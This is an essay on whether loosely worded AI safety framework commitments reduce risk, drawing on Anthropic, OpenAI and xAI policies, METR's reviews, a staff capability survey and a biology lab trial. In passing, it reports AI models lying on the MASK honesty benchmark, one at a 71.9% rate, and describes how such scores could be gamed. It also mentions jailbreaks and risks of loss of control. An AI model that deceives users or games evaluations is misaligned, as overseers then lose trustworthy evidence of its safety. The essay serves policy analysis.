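# Can imprecise AI safety commitments produce better safety outcomes?

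## Safety frameworks and the ways their wording can be imprecise

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks concentrate on AI systems that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or take over AI research itself. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

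METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, introduced the general idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks: the three above and Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve frameworks describe measures to prevent misuse of a released model. Only nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

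The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the companies still write them. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. The wording therefore matters more than it did when a framework was only a statement of intent.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, which are promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model shows a specified capability, and to delay if they are not. In 2025, for example, Anthropic set a capability threshold for biological weapons, meaning the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. Anthropic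 gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A model over the threshold needs a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), bounties for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 to some models since May 2025. Under its policy at the time, the company would have had to hold a model back if the required safeguards had not been ready.

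*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates two decisions. The first is whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. The second is whether the model, with its safeguards added, is safe enough to release or to train further. The Forum argues that separating them lets a developer avoid both paying for safeguards long before it needs them and starting on them too late. Each decision needs a criterion, and either criterion can be loosely worded.

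### Where the wording leaves room

A commitment is imprecise if its wording leaves open what counts as keeping it, when it applies, or how firmly it binds. Current frameworks contain examples of each.

The best-known open-ended term is "sufficiently" in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before the release of a model at the High level, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level, which could open new routes to harm, also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

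A company also leaves open what counts as keeping its promise when it has not yet said what it will do at higher levels of capability. Anthropic's early policies defined its safety levels through lists of required controls. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) keeps the ASL label for protections that already exist. For future levels, it calls a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should make about its risks. The policy says that a developer of a very capable model should make "a strong argument" about safety, and roughly what measures the argument would likely involve, but not which measures would be enough.

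The threshold determines when a commitment applies, and most companies define their thresholds in words. Anthropic uses the phrase "significantly help", and OpenAI's High threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they give flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still at an early stage. Qualitative thresholds are not the only option, since METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more on scores in quantitative tests.

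A threshold that includes a number can still require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends largely on whether AI capabilities are improving at double their earlier rate. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI training grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. This arithmetic is exact, but Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it will "observe or expect" the doubling, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

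Two well-informed parties can read that text differently. Anthropic's assessment of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on unpublished company data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. When the measured value is that close to 2, the conclusion depends on how the less precise words are interpreted.

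How firmly a commitment binds can depend on an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax a commitment in stated circumstances. OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's clause applies when Anthropic is ahead. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That last condition depends on Anthropic's own belief about its lead.

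Some published safety goals are explicitly non-binding. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains what the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly.

### Vague, revisable and non-binding text

People on both sides of the debate often use "vague" for any commitment that seems weak. That merges three different properties.

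OpenAI must meet the condition before it releases the model, but "sufficiently minimize" is vague, so it is unclear what meeting the condition requires.

Other commitments are exact but easy to change. Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months between rounds of testing. According to the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round three days late, and the next version of the policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests and that a short interval rushed them. It also admitted that the definition of the interval had been ambiguous, so even this rule was less precise than it looked. The specific deadline made a breach easier for outsiders to see, but they had no power to keep the deadline in place. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge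 of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023.

A third kind of text is precise but not binding. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat everything that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme could find against its chemical and biological filters. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would reach the goal, and if it had missed the deadline, it would only have had to explain why to the public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6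 October 2026, almost three months early.

Vague wording, easily revised text and non-binding goals are different weaknesses, and each has its own remedy. Defining terms makes vague wording precise, a demanding amendment procedure makes text harder to revise, and only someone with power over the company can make a non-binding goal binding. An argument for one kind of looseness also does not justify the others. If nobody yet knows how to measure a dangerous capability, that is a reason to describe the threshold in words, but not to make the safeguards optional once a model has crossed it.

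### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe part of this imprecision by distinguishing rules from standards. A rule fixes what is required before anyone acts, while a standard leaves someone to judge what is required when applying it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and the duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A driver who does 48 past a school in thick fog obeys the speed limit but breaches the duty of care, while one who does 53 on a clear, empty road breaks the limit but may still be driving with reasonable care.

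Anthropic's three-month interval was close to a rule, and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a standard. When a driver and an injured pedestrian disagree about reasonable care, a court decides, and courts have spent a long time working out what the phrase requires. Under a safety framework, by contrast, the company usually judges itself. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board must approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and would prefer that third parties eventually judge such arguments for the whole industry.

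### From the first framework to late 2026

- September 2023: Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was also the first framework of this type.
- December 2023: OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later.
- October 2024: Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.
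- April 2025: OpenAI reduced its capability levels to High and Critical and announced the clause on rivals' releases.
- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0, built around public goals and periodic Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models.
- August 2026: OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a coming model, Astra, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
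- 5 November 2026: OpenAI released a model that it rated Critical to a small group of vetted customers, as described in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.
- 10 November 2026: Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, on the strength of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner reported.
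- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation on advanced AI, and the company put off training its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### The claim in dispute

The claim under test is that some imprecise commitments reduce risk more than exact ones would. It only has to hold for some commitments, but showing that a company kept its promises is not enough, because a company can keep every one of its loose promises and be no safer. A vague commitment should be compared with an exact one that the same company could have written at the time, knowing what it knew then, and would have kept. It would be unfair to compare it with an ideal threshold that nobody knew how to write, or only with the worst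 exact rule anyone proposed.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, is the most prominent individual defender of the looser approach. Anthropic argues that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests and safeguards that future models will need. OpenAI makes firm commitments but leaves some of their terms open to interpretation, and it calls its framework a living document. Researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, have proposed that regulators start with broad principles and move towards specific rules as practice matures. METR originated the idea of if-then commitments, is their main cataloguer, and now reviews Anthropic's reports as an outside party.

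The critics want different things. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, doubts that Anthropic's policy constrains the company much. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, wants measurable thresholds and objected when Anthropic moved away from them in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an internationally enforced halt to the development of superhuman AI, and would consider even a better-worded company policy the wrong instrument.

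## The argument that exact requirements get met in letter rather than in purpose

Nobody can check safety directly, so an exact safety requirement has to name something that people can check instead, such as a test score or a particular control on a company's network. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure, because people work to improve the measure rather than what it stands for, as hospitals have done with waiting-time targets. If the law holds for safety frameworks, a company can meet an exact target without becoming safer. It may even become less safe if meeting the target takes effort away from more useful safety work.

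Holden Karnofsky made the fullest version of this argument in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He led the development of the new version, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis on GovAI's blog. He is therefore well placed to describe how the old policy worked, but he also has a stake in the new one.

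### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky argues that any rigid commitment makes the wrong thing harder to do later if the people who write it foresee the situation correctly, but makes the right thing harder to do if they don't. The less confident they are in their foresight, the worse a bet the commitment is. He also thinks a developer should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of burden on the business, because burdensome requirements with small benefits turn people against safety work in general.

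His argument starts with the engineers who have to carry out a requirement. They will usually try to achieve its purpose if they think it is sensible, but if they think it is unreasonable, they still have to comply, so they put their ingenuity into satisfying the text. Anthropic described a mild case of this when it complained that its three-month testing interval produced rushed tests.

The next step in the argument is that companies put their effort into whatever their policy names. Karnofsky's evidence is Anthropic's security work for ASL-3. Much of that work went into protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy to run it. The company concentrated on a few measures, above all limiting how much data could leave its network at once. Weights are very large files, so this limit makes them slow to steal.

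Karnofsky thinks the cap was a reasonable bet and that the policy made Anthropic build up its security faster than it otherwise would have. But he suspects that Anthropic underinvested in ordinary security, which consists of many small improvements that help against many kinds of attack, few of which have much to do with model weights in particular. He gives no figures for how Anthropic divided its effort, and he does not claim that a breach resulted.

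Exact wording may not have caused this. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard excluded such insiders, and he believes the company probably met that weaker requirement without the cap on outbound data. The staff turned a loosely worded standard into a few concrete measures and then concentrated their effort on those. Goodhart's law applies to any measure people adopt, including ones the official text never mentions.

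The last step concerns thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements. Under the old policy, the highest thresholds covered models that could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN-4) and models that could dramatically speed up AI progress (AI R&D-5). People generally took the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes at those levels. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

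Finding that a model had crossed one of those lines would therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought a pause would do the public little good, since competitors would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too weak to persuade governments. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. The distant requirements also did little to motivate people. Staff could gamble on long-shot projects or improve security gradually and hope that models reached the thresholds late.

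A second Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, supports the general claim. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that crisp thresholds tied to concrete safeguards lead to "misprioritization and bad outcomes" and distort incentives and judgement. Thomas also said he felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version, which makes him more credible than someone who had always disliked it.

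Still, all of this is testimony from people inside the company who favour the new policy. Karnofsky says he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls under pressure, though he is poorly placed to notice if it did. If he is right, the pressure had not yet distorted a decision, and the argument is about what it would have done as models improved.

### The requirement that worked

The ASL-3 safeguards required Anthropic to make its models robust against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky himself counts this as a success, and believes the company's models would not have become as robust without something very much like the old policy. Researchers prioritized the screening classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

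Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Product teams had to run them in live systems without making the service too slow or expensive, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Someone had to decide which customers deserved exemptions. Partners who served the models on their own platforms had to apply the same protections. These people had different managers and other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. A public requirement, which the Responsible Scaling Officer followed up across departments, gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is unsure whether this goal deserved so much of the company's energy, but he takes the effort as proof that a policy can make a company do difficult safety work.

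He attributes the difference between this case and the failures to whether the target was both ambitious and achievable. Jailbreak robustness was both. ASL-3 security was undemanding on one reading and out of reach on the other, and the highest levels were not close to achievable. This explanation doesn't depend on how precisely the target was worded.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about why the jailbreak requirement worked. Karnofsky thinks most of its force came from everyone in the company knowing that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. If so, a non-binding goal would keep much of that force, because missing it would still lead to embarrassment and bad performance reviews. Mowshowitz thinks the possibility of having to stop mattered more, and worries that without it the company will not invest enough in precautions. The jailbreak case can't show which mattered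 more, because Anthropic had a public goal and faced a possible release delay at the same time.

### An illustration of misdirected effort

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a badly aimed requirement could cost, and what sort of company would do better without it. The numbers are invented and only illustrative. Suppose a company puts *m* units of effort into the measure that a rule names and *u* units into everything else, and that

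safety value = 2√*m* + 3√*u*.

Because of the square roots, the first units spent on anything help more than later ones. The larger coefficient on *u* makes everything else combined worth more than the named measure.

A company free to divide 10 units as it likes does best when one more unit would add the same value in either place. That happens when *u* is 2.25 times *m*, or about 6.9 units to 3.1. A rule that requires 8 units on the named measure leaves only 2 for the rest, and a company that resents the rule may not use those.

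| Case | Named measure | Everything else | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, best split | 3.1 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| Rule demands 8, the other 2 still spent | 8 | 2 | 9.9 |
| Rule demands 8, the other 2 not spent | 8 | 0 | 5.7 |

The rule reduces the value by about 13% if the company still spends everything and by about half if it does only the minimum, which illustrates Karnofsky's concern.

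But a free company need not spend all 10 units. If it divides *B* units in the best way, it gets a value of √(13*B*). It has to spend more than about 7.5 units to beat 9.9, and more than about 2.5 to beat 5.7. A company that cares about safety will easily spend more than 2.5 units and may well spend more than 7.5. A company that does only what it is forced to do might spend less than 2.5, and then even this badly aimed rule would make it safer.

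The result also depends on the number in the rule. If the rule demands 5 units on the named measure and the company still spends the rest, the value is 11.2, almost as good as the best free choice. The loss in the table comes mostly from picking 8. Anyone arguing for looser wording on this ground needs to show that the people writing the exact version would get it badly wrong and that the company would work hard without it.

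### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI provides a real example of an exact threshold that demanded little. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) set out quantitative thresholds for misuse and for loss of control, meaning the danger that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system. The limit for loss of control used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will say things that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on LessWrong, quotes it, xAI's criterion for releasing a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

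A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would therefore have passed. The post's main complaint was that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model could tell the truth in every MASK scenario and still act dangerously in a situation the benchmark does not contain. xAI had not replied when the author republished the criticism in the AI Lab Watch newsletter about a week later.

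The score is also fairly easy to change. *The MASK Benchmark* reported that adding an instruction to always be honest improved models' honesty by about 12%, although they still lied in many cases. Of the benchmark's scenarios, 1,000 are public. A developer whose model was slightly over the limit could get under it by adding one sentence of instructions or by training on the public scenarios, and the model's behaviour elsewhere might not change.

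This shows that a number can look rigorous without protecting anyone. It is weaker evidence that xAI would have been safer with vaguer wording. The natural alternative, a promise that its models would be "acceptably honest", would have let xAI decide what counted as acceptable. With the number, outsiders could at least check the result. According to the LessWrong post, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which is clearly above the 50% limit. Under the vaguer promise, xAI could have called the model acceptable, and outsiders would have had little basis for objecting.

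The limit comes from the August 2025 text, which xAI has since replaced with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, so it may no longer apply. In the version dated 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) sorts the behaviour it tests into susceptibility to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses loss of control separately. A later version of the framework, dated 30 June (xAI, 2026), follows the risk categories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

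### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, but exact tests were no longer informative. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Version 3.0 dropped it later that month.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the company used automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that failed them could not plausibly replace a researcher, but one that passed might still be unable to, because the tests covered short tasks with clear scores and a researcher's job includes long, poorly defined ones. The tests could therefore rule out the threshold only while models kept failing them.

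Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, the model had to speed up low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model achieved 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 190-fold with the standard one. Yet on a supposedly easier test of everyday software engineering, it solved an average of 21.24 of 45 problems, just short of the 22.5 needed to pass. The results conflicted, and Anthropic said it would stop using the research tests that the model had saturated.

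Anthropic then based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether the model, with three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

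Several of the five who gave positive answers had made other statements that seemed to contradict those answers, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16, but wrote that the case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

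METR examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, not the August report that METR reviewed later. METR found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought there was a 45% chance and someone who thought there was almost none would have ticked the same box. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether stricter safeguards applied. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk.

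One of those five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR replied that "0 of 16" was inaccurate, and that after the follow-up fifteen people had given a chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. METR had only summaries of the conversations, but it saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

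METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of this model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly called the release correct but said that the process behind it was breaking down. He responded "Yikes" to the staff survey, though he thought that every other company's system was worse.

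This case supports part of Karnofsky's argument. The exact tests had become poor measures of the ability that mattered, and a rule that treated passing them as crossing the threshold would probably have given the wrong answer. But the case is a poor example of the pressure he describes, because crossing the threshold would have required little more of Anthropic. The policy called only for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided to write that case anyway. With the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to do so for every more capable model, so that compliance would not depend on such a difficult and subjective judgement.

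### What the critics answer

Critics can accept most of what Karnofsky reports about the old policy and still deny that exact wording was to blame. The pressure he felt came from what would follow if a model crossed a threshold, and Anthropic would feel it under any wording that led to a pause. The requirements that put the most pressure on Anthropic's judgement were also among the least precise in its policy. According to Anthropic's system card, the company had not yet worked out the safeguards for AI R&D-5 in detail, and Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the standards for the higher levels.

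Loosening the text can also create new incentives to understate risk. Williams and Freund consider what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause and relied on the escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. The clause was based on the idea that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk, so Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its contribution was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund conclude that dropping the commitment openly was better than either using the clause or leaving in place a promise that the company would not honour.

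Karnofsky's remedy is consistent with this diagnosis. Version 3.0 removes the automatic pause and calls for public reports on risk, which he expects to be more honest because an unwelcome finding no longer has such drastic consequences. A company could reduce those consequences without making its thresholds any vaguer, although a finding with no consequences is easy to ignore.

A different reply is that vague text moves the gaming of a requirement into private judgement, where it leaves fewer traces. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's new approach as making "reasonable-to-us arguments" and then deciding that the benefits exceed the risks. This can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because people who want a particular answer can choose which evidence to question, and a survey with no pass mark gives them room to do so. METR could identify the problem with the follow-ups because Anthropic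 had published the original split of answers and then shared more details in private.

Companies can change exact limits too, but when both figures are published, outsiders can see the change and ask whether it is justified. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts used the model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The company had said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, after further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, so a model would have to perform better before it raised concern. The change did not affect the outcome, because participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Those using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, which is not far from the old limit.

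Critics also answer that Goodhart's law is mainly a problem for single measures with no margin for error. A developer can require safeguards well before the dangerous level, so that a test result that slightly understates the danger does no harm. Anthropic got some of this benefit when it wrote its case for Opus 4.6 without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. A wide margin is easy to adopt when the safeguard is a document, but when the safeguard is a pause, a wider margin means pausing earlier, which brings back the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

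Several measures are harder to game than one if they have different weaknesses. Anthropic's research tests covered quite different technical problems, but nearly all were short and had a clear score, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them together. METR suggested adding other kinds of evidence by tracking how fast algorithms become more efficient and how much a company spends on the various inputs to AI research. For the survey, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. These changes would make the judgement more exact and seem unlikely to draw effort away from anything important.

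In the invented example above, a rule that demanded 3 units on the named measure and 5 on everything else would guarantee a value of about 10.2, even if the company spent nothing more. A company not bound by the rule would have to spend about 8 units to match it. The second demand is hard to write, though. "Everything else" in Anthropic's security work meant many small improvements, and a rule can require them only by listing them or by asking for good security in general. A list would give the staff more targets and still miss some things, while a general request would bring back the judgement the exact rule was meant to replace.

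## The argument that the science is too immature to fix in writing

Developers also defend loose wording by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to write exact requirements well. Their tests become uninformative as models improve. Better studies take so long that newer models are on sale before the results arrive. Nobody knows which safeguards will be enough for models several generations away. If all this is right, a company that binds itself to an exact threshold today is binding itself partly to a guess.

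Even a company of honest people who ignored the commercial consequences would have trouble deciding what number to write down. This argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone gaming a measure or feeling pressure to find that a model is safe.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and its main example was biological weapons. Like Anthropic's tests of research ability, quick tests for this risk, such as sets of questions about laboratory procedures, are informative only while models fail them. A model that passes may still be of little use to a novice who wants to make a weapon, because answering written questions is different from guiding an untrained person through weeks of laboratory work.

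Passing the quick tests therefore removes the evidence that a model is safe without showing that it is dangerous. Anthropic calls this state the zone of ambiguity and says its models are now in it for biology. Models began passing the quick tests early. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

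When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could apply its own safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, and an uncertain result made a weak case for action.

The higher safety levels raised a different problem, because the protections they required might be far out of reach for one company. Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would cover. It illustrated the difficulty with a security standard from the research organisation RAND, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

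That example doesn't support the argument from immature science very well. RAND was able to write the standard down, but Anthropic could not meet it. That may be a good reason to change a commitment, but it is not a reason to word one vaguely. The biology tests support the argument better, because the company does not know what its models can do in biology.

### What a large laboratory trial found

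Anthropic looked for better evidence, partly by supporting what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. It reported that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

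The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates.

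| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial didn't show that AI helped novices complete them. But AI may have helped with parts of the work. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

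That range runs from a moderate hindrance to a large help. It is wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

A bigger trial would have been better at detecting an effect. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. METR says the actual trial cost $1.9 million and that most of the costs of such studies are fixed. Finding people to run them was the larger obstacle, since this one needed four people's full attention for over a year. The science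 is therefore immature partly because people had invested so little in it.

The trial can also help separate uncertainty about the models from uncertainty about the wording. Anthropic's threshold depended on the words "significantly help", so even if the researchers had measured a 1.4-fold effect perfectly, readers could still disagree about whether it was significant. If the threshold had instead been a doubling of novices' success at tasks like these, the trial would not have settled whether the models met it, because the estimate's range includes a doubling. If it had been a tripling, Anthropic could have reported that mid-2025 models were probably below it. An exact threshold could therefore have given a usable answer, depending on where it was set, while the vague one gave no clear answer.

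None of this measures the risk of an attack directly. The participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and a determined person might learn to use the models better than they did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

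This may not have been the trial Anthropic meant. Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and part of their funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member. But they do not list Anthropic itself as a funder, and Anthropic did not name its trial. Their study was published on 18 February 2026, and six days later an Anthropic employee described the results of the company's randomised trial as still forthcoming.

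The complaint about timing fits this trial, whether or not it was the one meant. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants gained access to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, and by the time the results were published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. In a METR post, one of the trial's authors proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each model in between. He or she thinks this would be enough only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. A company that has published its model's weights cannot take them back.

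### Deciding now or deciding later

The usual account of this choice comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's article *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow argues that rules and standards differ only in whether their content is decided before or after people act. A rule can therefore be complex, and a standard can become more definite over time as decisions in earlier cases settle its meaning.

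Kaplow then compared costs. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to investigate the subject and settle the details in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict how a court will read it, and the court has to do the investigation that the lawmakers skipped. The choice therefore depends mostly on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. The rule is cheaper after ten applications. If a situation may arise only once, the effort of working out the details in advance is mostly wasted.

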